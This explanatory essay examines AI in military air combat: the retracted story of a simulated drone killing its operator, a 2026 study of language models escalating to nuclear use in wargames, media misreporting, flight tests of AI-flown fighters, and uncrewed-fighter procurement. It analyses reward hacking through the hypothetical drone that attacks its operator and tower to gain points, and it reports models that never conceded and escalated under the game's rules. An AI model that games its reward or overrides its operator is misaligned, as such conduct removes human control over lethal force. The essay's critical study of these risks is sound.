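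The correction came quickly, and many outlets carried it. The War Zone added an update to its report, although the article's web address still describes a drone that "went full Terminator" in an Air Force test. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog on June 1 and later added a correction below it. The Daily Beast reported the correction as a colonel "backtracking", under a headline that still referred to a simulated drone. That wording left room for readers to suspect a cover-up.

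The story kept circulating on social media after the denial. In *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, Tuquero (2023) fact-checked an Instagram video from June 2, the day of the denial, that presented the killing as real. A copy of the society's original article saved on Readwise, a reading service, still has no correction.

### Why people believed it

Hamilton's job made him a credible source. The society's article said he worked on "robot F-16s that are able to dogfight", presumably the X-62A, which at that point had fought only virtual enemies.

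The story also described a real problem that researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Exploiting errors in a simulator's physics is one example, and Falco's head-on attacks were a milder one.

A little arithmetic shows how the drone's scoring could go wrong. Suppose there are $n$ missile sites worth one point each, and the operator forbids attacks on a fraction $v$ of them. An obedient drone scores $n(1-v)$. If killing the operator costs $c$ points but lets the drone attack every site, it scores $n-c$. Killing the operator therefore pays whenever

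$$c < nv$$

With ten sites and three refusals, any penalty below three points is too small to deter killing the operator. A larger penalty removes the reason to kill the operator but doesn't protect the tower. The most useful part of Hamilton's story is that a penalty for one bad action can leave another way to reach the same result.

Killing the operator gains the drone points only if it may fire without a response from the operator. If every attack needs an explicit "yes", the drone has no permission to attack anything once the operator is dead. Hamilton's account is vague about which rule applied, and a safer design could depend on this.

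A simulation would also have had to include the operator and the tower as objects the drone could hit. During training, the drone would have had to attack one of them, probably by chance, before the higher score could reinforce the behavior. Someone could build such a simulation, but more likely as a deliberate test of this problem than by accident. The thought experiment shows that a badly designed reward could favor killing the operator, but it provides no evidence of how often training would produce such a drone.

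### Simulated nuclear crises that did take place

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran actual simulations of what AI would choose in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

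On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Payne scored each option for escalation but hid the scores from the models.

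The models' choices, as a share of the games each one played, were as follows:

| Highest level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| "Tactical use" or above | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or above | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | At most 14% |

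Tactical weapons are for military targets on or near the battlefield, while strategic strikes in this game were aimed at cities. Strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents. When a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulator had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the simulator turned both into strategic war.

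The 95% figure for tactical use may be slightly too high. Payne counted every action from the first tactical strike upward, including two that are only threats to destroy cities. He mentions three times when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came in three separate games with no later strike, the number of games with actual nuclear use falls from 20 to 17, or 81%, which is still very high.

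### What the game rewarded

Payne's models did not learn the game by trial and error, so they were not exploiting a reward as the drone in Hamilton's story did, though the game's rules still matter.

The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". He suggests that the models' training may explain this, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the scoring rules, a side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose ground.

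Under another rule, threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne included the rule to represent the importance of crossing the nuclear threshold, but it also gave a reason to cross it to any side that wanted effective threats.

Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that launches nuclear weapons after reading this may be following its instructions.

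The rules can't explain everything, because the three models behaved differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the deadline games also included the most threatening briefings.

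Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the escalation comes from the training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. This explanation is plausible, but Payne's games don't test it. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players and say in the subtitle of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they don't know.

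Changing one part of the briefing at a time is a better way to find out. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does this by comparing a plain scenario with versions that add an existential threat or mention a particular kind of nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English, and examines whether the language of the prompt can make models more restrained.

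### What happened to the 95%

Most headlines made it clear that Payne's crises were simulated. They were less reliable about what the models had done.

Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) turned a share of games into what sounds like a share of decisions. Payne counted 28 choices at the tactical level or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or 11%. A low rate per choice can easily produce a high rate per game. An average game had about 31 choices, and if each had an independent 9% chance of being nuclear, the share of games with at least one would be

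$$1-(1-0.09)^{31} \approx 95\%$$

Real choices in a crisis aren't independent, but the example shows how far apart the two percentages can be.

The title of OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, is defensible only if one battlefield strike counts as nuclear war. Many readers would picture destroyed cities, which Payne found to be rare. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly gave the count as 20 of 21 games, but its headline also reported that the models launched strategic strikes three times, without separating Gemini's choice from the two accidents. This mistake is easy to make because several footnotes in Payne's paper describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen strategic war.

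TechSpot made the most serious error when it reported that unintended escalation occurred in 86% of games, "meaning the AIs chose actions" that went beyond their own reasoning. The simulator generated these accidents at random, and the models did not choose them.

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quoted Payne's reassurance that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", then ended with "AI likes nukes (for now)." It also reported that every model repeatedly used tactical weapons in nearly all the simulations, which is wrong for GPT-5.2.

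Some of the confusion came from King's College London. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for the university's website, Payne (2026) wrote that opponents backed down 25% of the time after a tactical nuclear strike. The paper gives 25% as the figure for all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. For actions at the tactical level and above, it gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. The university's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) had a milder headline than most newspapers would have used, but at least one side signaled in every game, and 95% was the share of games in which both sides did.

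### Evidence about choices

Falco won under generous rules but still showed ability, because few pilots could aim that well. A model needs almost no ability to select "Limited Nuclear Use" from a list. Payne's games show only which circumstances led a model to select it, and how often, so the wording of a briefing matters even more than the rules did in AlphaDogfight.

They also can't show whether AI is more reckless than people, because no humans played. Panda and Reddie similarly argue that such games provide data on language models, not on how human leaders would behave.

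Payne's strongest result for potential users of these models is how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed between scenarios. If Payne had run only the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 would have looked like the cautious model. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames can expose failures but can't establish that a model is safe to use in planning or a crisis.

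## Converted F-16s and uncrewed fighters: how much of the simulator remains in today's flight tests

While Payne's language models chose moves from a list, other AI agents flew real fighters between May 2025 and November 2026: converted F-16s, Sweden's Gripen E and new uncrewed jets, as well as the X-62A.

These tests added live sensors, real opponents and real missiles, which AlphaDogfight lacked, but no single test combined all three. Nobody could fire a missile at a crewed jet, and when an uncrewed YFQ-42A fired a real missile, its target existed only as data. The available evidence also suggests that people still decided whether to shoot.

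| Test | What the agent controlled | Opponent | Sensor data | Weapons | Supervisor | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripen E with Centaur, May–June 2025 | Maneuvers and advice on when to fire | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Live | No live shot | Safety pilot aboard | Completed maneuvers and firing cues |
| X-62A missile evasion, announced February 2026 | Evasive maneuvers | A missile, almost certainly simulated | Unclear | None | Pilots aboard | More than 100 test points, no evasion rate |
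| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Maneuvers into an intercept position | Crewed T-38 | Live infrared | None mentioned | Pilots aboard | 27 intercepts in 8 flights |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | Flight between takeoff and landing | None mentioned | The jet's own sensors, use unclear | None mentioned | Pilot aboard | The agent flew the jet |
| Two FQ-44As, October 2026 | Formation flying and coordinated maneuvers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Operator on the ground | Completed maneuvers |
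| Gripen E with Saab's agents, announced November 2026 | The aircraft, in long-range combat scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Validated", no score |
| YFQ-42A missile shot, announced November 2026 | Unclear | Digital target | Digital target data | Real AIM-120 missile | Operator | The missile left the weapons bay |

### An ordinary F-16 with an AI switch

In the VENOM program, DARPA and the US Air Force convert standard F-16s so that an agent can fly them. According to the US Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, the converted jets began flying in June 2026, at first only to check that the new equipment worked safely. In July a test pilot took off, handed control to an agent, and then resumed control to land.

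The conversion kit connects the agent to the jet's flight controls and mission systems, and the pilot can turn the agent on or off with a switch. The kit also includes an automatic throttle, which, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, gives the agent control of thrust. The kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged.

VENOM is a harder test of flying than the X-62A. The X-62A imitated a simulated F-16, so its software could hide some of the differences between the simulator and a real jet. A VENOM agent has to cope with the quirks of the particular F-16 it is flying. DARPA has several of these jets. If one agent flies all of them equally well, it probably doesn't depend on one exact flight model.

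DARPA (2026) calls the arrangement "human-on-the-loop", which usually means a person watches and can step in but doesn't have to approve each action. In VENOM that person sits in the cockpit. The operator of an uncrewed jet would have to step in by radio, which an enemy could jam.

DARPA's announcement of the July flight mentions no opponent, mock fight or score. Patrick Highland, who was about to take over the next phase, nevertheless said the flights offered "an early glimpse of how AI agents may begin actively transforming air warfare". James Valpiani, the outgoing program manager and former head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, was more careful, saying that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

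### Testing agents under the same rules as pilots

Valpiani made a bigger claim to Aerospace America, the magazine of a US engineering society. He said the new flights would put agents under "exactly the same conditions" as human pilots in training. The agents would have the same sensors, communications and limits on what they know, and the same "weapons flyout models", programs that calculate where a missile would go if fired.

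The missiles will still be simulated, just as they already are for pilots. This is much fairer than AlphaDogfight, in which Falco received exact numbers while Banger had to read a display. If agents beat good pilots under these conditions, it will be hard to dismiss the result as a product of perfect information.

An agent's winning tactic could still be a product of the missile model, since agents learn to exploit a simulator's flaws during training. If a certain turn always evaded the simulated missile, a pilot who flies a few practice fights a week might never discover it, but an agent with thousands of simulated hours probably would. Testers could check for this by switching to a different missile model without retraining the agent.

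Valpiani also called the flights "kind of the final step in proving out the technology". They may be for DARPA, which plans to hand the agents to the Air Force's program for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), the uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. But live weapons, an operational test and combat would come later.

He told the magazine that all earlier work on AI combat by DARPA and the Air Force had used "some kind of white card" or simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. A white card is a stand-in that exercise organizers supply for something that doesn't happen. This was broadly true of the 2022 and 2023 flights. Valpiani called the agents' information "perfect", although Hefron had described the opponent's data in 2023 as noisier than a simulator's. It was no longer true of the X-62A, which had flown with a live infrared sensor in April 2026. The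 Air Force didn't announce those flights until August, after Valpiani's interview.

### AIR and the problems that dogfights avoided

The converted F-16s will mainly serve AI Reinforcements (AIR), DARPA's program for combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. DARPA has spent more than $132 million on it. The program's web page, *AIR*, lists "previously avoided" problems that agents must solve before they are useful in real combat: working with real sensors, fighting in larger groups, adapting to changing conditions, and dealing with uncertainty and deception.

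These are largely the things that critics said were missing from AlphaDogfight, so DARPA's own description supports them.

AIR plans to train agents in roughly the order pilots learn. The agents will start with dogfights, move to one-against-one fights at growing distances, then fly with wingmen, first two against two and finally four against four. They will also face electronic warfare and use simulated missiles. Valpiani said a new pilot may need one to two years to become good at four-against-four combat.

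Part of the difficulty is the number of choices. If each of $n$ aircraft on one side has to pick one of $n$ enemies to attack, the side can divide its targets in

$$n^n$$

ways. That is 1 way in a duel, 4 ways with two aircraft on each side and 256 ways with four. The aircraft then have to agree on one of them, keep out of each other's way and decide again when the enemy moves, possibly without a working radio.

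Simulated AIR fights began well before the flights, and by April 2025 the Air Force had run them one-against-one and two-against-two, both within and beyond visual range. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, Li and Castor used machine learning to predict who would win simulated two-against-two intercepts flown by AIR agents. A good predictor could show engineers which early mistakes tend to lead to a loss. It could also point to new tactics, but it couldn't distinguish a new tactic from a flaw in the simulator, because it learned from the same simulated fights. Javorsek had earlier raised the same worry about a "weird digital artifact".

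AIR's other main aim addresses this problem more directly. DARPA wants simulation models that represent their own uncertainty and improve as data comes in. An agent that trains against many plausible versions of an enemy missile gains less from exploiting the quirks of any one version. But a model can only account for uncertainty that its builders know about or its data reveals, and a secret weapon might behave unlike any of the simulated versions.

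In August, Highland told Shephard that the "planned evolution" was from single aircraft to several at once (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* introduced the plan by saying that AI systems "routinely" fly mock dogfights and that combat beyond visual range is the next step. "Next step" fairly describes DARPA's schedule, but it can suggest that an agent skilled at dogfights is already halfway to being capable of combat beyond visual range.

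### The Gripen E flights

Between May 28 and June 3, 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab flew a Gripen E three times with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. Sweden's defense procurement agency paid for the work. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reported that by the third flight, Centaur was ready to face a piloted Gripen D.

The third flight is one of the most informative tests so far. According to Defense Mirror's *Saab Tests AI Co-Pilot in Gripen Fighter Jet for First Time*, the Gripen E tracked its opponent with live sensor data. In the X-62A's 2023 dogfights, the opposing jet sent its position to the agent. Saab also varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes withheld command-and-control data, which a fighter normally receives from outside. Such changes are more informative than repeating one easy setup because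 they show whether the agent relies on a particular starting position or source of information.

According to Saab's press release, which appears in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), the AI agent Centaur maneuvered on its own and "cued the pilot to fire". The opposing aircraft also had a pilot, so any shot had to be imaginary. Nordic Defence Sector adds that a safety pilot in the Gripen E was ready to take control. The flights therefore tested how Centaur approached an enemy and when it advised a shot, but not whether a missile would have hit.

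Saab called the flights a success based on those maneuvers and cues. That is a reasonable standard for a first test of whether the software worked in the jet, but it doesn't measure how often the software would win, and three flights would be too few to estimate that well.

The Week's headline, *Saab's Gripen E fighter jet lets AI to take full control* (2025), left out the pilot's role in firing. The article also repeated Reuters' statement that Saab's flights were the first publicly known test of AI in a fighter jet beyond visual range. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents had already done this on the X-62A in December 2022, against a simulated enemy. Saab's flights may well have been the first such test against a real aircraft.

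In November 2026 Saab announced more Gripen E trials. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents were Saab's own, not Centaur, and had trained for "millions" of simulated hours. Even two million hours is about 228 years, more than seven times as much practice as Falco had.

Halldale's article states that the agents' ability in combat beyond visual range "has now been validated under real flight conditions", but it does not mention an opponent, weapons, the number of flights or any score. Without those details, "validated" means very little. The trials show that Saab can put its own agents into a production fighter and let them fly it, but not whether the agents would win a fight.

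### Evading a missile that wasn't there

Tests of the X-62A have also moved beyond dogfights. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its agents had flown the jet in a "missile evasion scenario". Students at the Test Pilot School helped design the scenario, gave feedback on the agents and flew them through more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist.

The agents first trained in a fast simulator, which Lockheed says ran billions of missions. People then tested them in a more detailed F-16 simulator before any flight. Using both simulators makes sense. Running a billion missions in one day would take more than 11,000 every second, so the fast simulator probably has to use simple physics, and the slower one can catch some of the resulting mistakes.

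Lockheed said the flights demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that what the agents learned in simulation also worked in the real jet. That may be true of the flying, but the missile was almost certainly simulated in these flights too, because nobody fires a live missile at a jet with people aboard.

This limits what the transfer can show. Let $J$ be the agent's average score, and give it two labels, one for the jet and one for the missile, each either simulated ($s$) or real ($r$). The full simulation gap then has an upper limit that splits into two parts:

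$$|J_{ss} - J_{rr}| \le |J_{ss} - J_{rs}| + |J_{rs} - J_{rr}|$$

Flights with a real jet and a simulated missile can measure the first term on the right. The second term, which comes from replacing the simulated missile with a real one, remains unknown.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent escapes 90% of simulated missiles in the simulator and 88% of them when flying a real aircraft. That gap of 2 percentage points would suggest excellent transfer. If real missiles were better than the simulated ones and the agent escaped only half of them, the full gap would be 40 points, and more flights against the same simulated missile would not reveal it.

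The reported total of 100 test points doesn't give an escape rate either. A test point is a condition that testers plan to try, and they can complete one even if the imaginary missile hits. Real evasion also involves flares, jamming and clouds of radar-reflecting strips, and it isn't clear whether the agents controlled any of these.

The students also gave feedback on software that monitors how closely an agent's behavior in flight matches its behavior in simulation. This software was the most promising part of the project, but it got little attention. Its results, if published, would provide the kind of measurements that are mostly missing for the earlier X-62A flights.

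### Real sensor data for the X-62A

In April 2026 the X-62A carried a pod that finds aircraft by their heat, and an AI agent used the pod's data to intercept a real T-38 training jet. The X-62A made 27 intercepts in eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) contrasted these flights with earlier tests that "relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs".

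This removed one of the biggest simplifications of the 2023 dogfights, though perhaps not completely. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the pod tracked the T-38 and passed targeting information to the agent, which flew the jet into position. So the agent had to cope with the errors and delays of a real sensor, but the pod seems to have picked out the target.

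Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed published the number of attempts. If the agent succeeded in 27 out of 27 attempts, and the attempts were independent, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true success rate is about 89%. If it needed 40 attempts to get 27 successes, its observed rate was only 68%. It would also help to know whether the T-38 tried to escape, because reaching a good position behind a cooperative trainer is much easier than reaching one behind an enemy who has noticed you.

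Ron Fehlen, who runs the Lockheed division responsible, said the AI had worked "aboard an operational combat aircraft". The aircraft, the X-62A, began as a fighter but has been a test aircraft for decades. That description would fit the Gripen E better. Lockheed also called the flights a "combat test", although its announcement mentions no weapons.

The X-62A still lacks a radar that an agent can use. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the next phase will add one, along with more computing power and modern data links. Heat sensors are useful because they don't reveal the aircraft carrying them. But a single heat sensor doesn't measure distance as directly as radar does, and distance is essential for deciding whether a missile can reach its target.

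### Two jets without pilots

On October 26, 2026, two uncrewed FQ-44A Fury jets flew in formation over a Nevada test range and carried out coordinated tactics for combat beyond visual range. The defense company Anduril makes the aircraft. The agent was Hivemind, from Shield AI, the company that bought Falco's maker. Hivemind had made its first flight on the type by February, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). (The Y marks a prototype.)

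These jets have no cockpit, so no safety pilot could take over from inside. An operator on the ground gave general instructions but did not steer continuously, according to an AI-generated summary that accompanies *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), an article in a Greek aviation magazine. The summary also mentions future tests with larger formations and limited communications.

Tests with limited communications will be important because the Fury flight showed only that two real jets can coordinate when their links work. Like ALPHA in 2016, it did not show what happens when an enemy jams those links.

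It is less clear what the two jets were coordinating against, and a US Navy test from around the start of 2026 shows why this matters. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, reported that two real BQM-177A jets, normally used as targets, defended patrol areas under autonomous control. Headlines about autonomous jets defending an area would be accurate about the jets, but their leader was a virtual F/A-18 and the approaching enemies were simulated.

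NAVAIR's announcement is also easy to misread. An official said it was the first time the Navy had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator". The phrase means that the operator couldn't see the jets, and doesn't refer to combat beyond visual range.

Coverage of the Fury flight mislabeled the kind of combat, much as reporters had ten years earlier when they called ALPHA's missile fights dogfights. The web address of the Greek article calls the tactics "coordinated dogfight maneuvers", though the text describes engagements beyond visual range. This may just be a loose translation, since the Greek word in the headline can mean either an air battle or a dogfight. Stassis (2026), *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, gives the correct kind of combat in the summary, but pilots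 often use the headline's phrase "air combat maneuvers" for close-range fighting.

### Who decides to fire

To shoot down a target with a missile, a person or a machine has to find the target, identify it as an enemy, fly to a good firing position, approve the shot and release the missile. The missile then has to reach the target. Since the 1990s, the AIM-120 has steered itself with its own radar near the end of its flight, so a hit can involve a lot of automation without any AI agent.

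The YFQ-42A, a second type of uncrewed jet for the US Air Force, fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert in November 2026. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes an Air Force release that says earlier flights had checked that "operator commands were executed precisely by the platform". This strongly suggests that a person ordered the launch. The test was mainly of whether the aircraft and missile could exchange data and whether the missile would leave the internal weapons bay cleanly.

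Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that the missile's target was digital. Using a digital target is safe and much cheaper than destroying a drone, and the test can still show whether the launch worked. But because there was no physical target to hit, the outcome of the attack could only be calculated.

Greenbaum (2026) covered the test for SlashGear in *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles*. The headline uses the plural "missiles," although Rogoway describes one missile. The rest is defensible, but the words "autonomous" and "fires" together make it sound as if the jet decided to shoot.

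The Fury had fired its own first AIM-120 nearly six months earlier. TechRadar promoted its report on the shot, *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026), as a "world first" in which a drone "proves it can track and strike targets". The shot was at most a first for the American program, because Turkey's Kizilelma and Australia's MQ-28, both similar uncrewed jets, had fired missiles in late 2025.

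Kizilelma's missile shot down an aerial target, according to an earlier report from Rogoway's site. The hit is better evidence that the weapon works than a shot at a digital target would be. It would be evidence of an agent's good judgment only if the agent, rather than an operator or another aircraft, had found the target and chosen to fire. Rogoway mentions the Turkish and Australian shots only briefly, as similar test firings, and a hit alone doesn't show who made those decisions.

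The division of labor in the American jets is fairly clear, with a person pointing out the enemy and the software working out how to fly there. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes CCAs as semi-autonomous, meaning they maneuver on their own but take direction from crewed fighters. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave a Fury "high-level directives" in flight in October 2026. Lyndon Bartlett, an officer in the unit preparing the jets for service, has spoken of checking that "the button I push to say 'target'" works properly.

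This is a sensible use of what agents have shown they can do, and it also means a successful CCA mission would not show that an AI can fight alone. Researchers would have to separate the pilot's contribution from the agent's, for example by flying the same mission with a simpler autopilot that obeys the same commands.

### Exercises, operational tests and combat

None of the flights in the table was an operational test or combat. The American CCAs were only just reaching large exercises in early December 2026. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on December 3 that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, where they would join crewed fighters. The MQ-28 had taken part in another large exercise, Valiant Shield, earlier in the year.

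Emerald Flag should test things that a duel can't, such as whether pilots can manage the drones while doing their own jobs and whether everyone's radios and data links work together. But Bartlett expected the drones to play only a small part. The exercise also falls short of an operational test, because an experimental unit that works with these drones full time is flying the missions, rather than an ordinary squadron. The Air Force plans to field its first operational CCAs toward the end of the decade, although it has already ordered both types into production.

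## How the results entered purchasing decisions

In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two types of uncrewed fighter into production, although neither had completed an operational test. A simulator win clearly contributed to some of the steps before that order. A defense secretary cited the 5–0 result when he promised live trials, and the winning company was acquired within a year. The win's link to the aircraft purchase is much weaker. The Air Force has publicly justified the purchase by the number of jets it needs, their price and how soon they could arrive, and hardly at all by how well an AI agent fights.

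### Esper's promise

On September 9, 2020, less than three weeks after Falco beat Banger, Defense Secretary Mark Esper told a Pentagon conference on AI that the agent's "resounding victory" showed algorithms could outperform humans "in virtual dogfights". He said the simulations would culminate in a real-world competition between full-size aircraft in 2024, as *A Fighter Pilot Will Dogfight an AI-Controlled Jet in 2024, Esper Says* (2020) reported.

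Esper's account of the match was accurate because it included the word "virtual." Breaking Defense noted that he immediately added that AI's role was to support human decision-makers. But he also spoke of machine learning's "tectonic impact" on future war, which is a broad conclusion to draw from five simulated gunfights.

DARPA's ACE program already planned to move from simulators to aircraft when Esper used the AlphaDogfight win as an occasion to set a public deadline for the live trials. DARPA had described AlphaDogfight beforehand as a way to "energize and expand" the group of AI developers who could work on ACE.

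Breaking Defense reported that one-against-one flights were scheduled for early 2023, two-against-one flights for that summer and two-against-two flights for the end of the year. Janes (2020) put the last stage a year later, probably because the US government's fiscal year 2024 began in October 2023. The Pentagon tentatively planned to use L-39s, small training jets. Pilots would manage the wider battle while the AI flew, and sensors would measure the pilots' attention and stress to gauge how much they trusted it.

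The X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, about six months behind that schedule but ahead of Esper's deadline. Public accounts describe only one-on-one fights, and the Air Force kept the score secret.

### What Shield AI bought, and how it described it

Four days after the match, Heron's Brett Darcey said the company wanted to get its algorithms onto real drones. According to Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, Heron had until then been a minor subcontractor on Skyborg, an Air Force project to build autonomous drones cheap enough to lose in combat. Its subcontract came through APL, the laboratory that hosted the trials.

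Shield AI announced on July 22, 2021, that it had bought Heron. The announcement, which Intelligence Community News carried, described Heron as a company "known for decisively defeating an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5-0". This is the best-documented commercial effect of the trials, because the buyer itself cited the score when it announced the purchase.

The score was correct, but the sentence did not mention a simulator, so only readers who knew what the AlphaDogfight Trials were would know that the score came from one. Shield AI went further and said that Heron had built the most advanced AI pilot for fighter aircraft in the United States (Janes, 2021). The trials could show only that Falco had the best results among eight teams, under rules that favored steady aim over good positioning.

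Army Technology quoted the company's prediction that militaries without AI pilots "won't stand a chance", along with its plan to put such pilots on sixth-generation fighters and the largest class of military drones. The prediction is about war between whole air forces, and a gun duel with perfect state information provides almost no evidence for or against it.

The announcement also cited China's recent report of an AI pilot that could defeat its best human pilots. That claim came with no rules or score, yet it became a reason to deploy American agents faster. Such claims can reinforce each other, because each side has a motive to publicize its own wins and to accept the other's at face value.

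Shield AI's pitch had changed by February 2026, when the Air Force named it a software supplier for its uncrewed fighters. Its chief executive, Gary Steele, stressed years of "building, testing, and flying mission autonomy in the real world", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Real flights are better evidence for a customer than a simulator score, and by then Shield AI had flown its agents on the X-62A and other aircraft.

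### Where the figure of 1,000 aircraft came from

The Air Force's CCA program for uncrewed fighters is the largest purchase that a simulator win might have influenced. Its best-known number has a simple origin. The research service of the US Congress explains in Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) that in 2023 the Air Force assumed two drones for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters:

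$$2 \times 500 = 1{,}000$$

The calculation does not depend on how well an agent fights. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, presented the figure in March 2023, six months before an agent first fought a crewed jet in the air. A year later, he told Congress that the long-term total could be between 1,000 and 2,000.

Five companies won initial contracts in 2024. The Air Force narrowed them to Anduril and General Atomics later that year for the first batch, Increment 1. The money grew as follows:

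| Budget | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | $711.7 million | Development and testing |
| Reconciliation act, 2025 | $678 million | Development and testing |
| Fiscal 2026 request | $126.4 million | $111.4 million for development and testing, $15 million for procurement |
| Fiscal 2027 request | $996.5 million | Procurement |
| Fiscal 2027 request | $150 million | Advance procurement for 2028 |

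The first three rows come from the Congressional Research Service and the last two from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. The Air Force also counted the $678 million in its 2026 budget, for a total of $804.4 million, so adding that total to the reconciliation money would count the $678 million twice.

The Air Force raised its procurement request 66-fold in one year, to $996.5 million, before choosing which aircraft to buy. The budget documents gave no quantity, but budget testimony to Congress in April 2026 set out a plan to buy more than 150 before fiscal 2031, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026). Published price estimates range from $5 million to $30 million per aircraft, so the request would buy between 33 and 199 if all of it went on airframes. Asia Times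 reported criticism that the target price had already climbed from $3 million to between $25 million and $30 million, which would undermine the point of a cheap drone.

The timing also suggests that AlphaDogfight did not lead directly to the increase in funding. Air Force requests for AI and autonomy stayed modest for a decade, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a think-tank analysis, and the large increase for CCA came only in spring 2024, nearly four years after the match. The increase did come a few months after DARPA briefed Kendall on tests that the AI "wins routinely". The briefing may well have strengthened his confidence, but he was already asking for 1,000 aircraft before it.

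The Congressional Research Service credits a decade of work on autonomy by the Air Force, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, without singling out AlphaDogfight. That seems about right. The match made autonomous air combat easier to believe in, but no public document shows that it changed a purchasing decision.

### The evidence behind each decision

In February 2026 the Air Force announced that software from Shield AI and RTX Collins, a large avionics maker, worked with a government-owned standard for connecting autonomy software to aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents this as proof of a new way of buying. The result is good evidence that the Air Force can change software suppliers without redesigning a jet, but it doesn't show that either supplier's software fights well.

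The production decision came in June, four months early. The Air Force said in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 "meet rigorous mission requirements" and were the most capable and cost-effective choices. The statement gives no test results. It sets a goal of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

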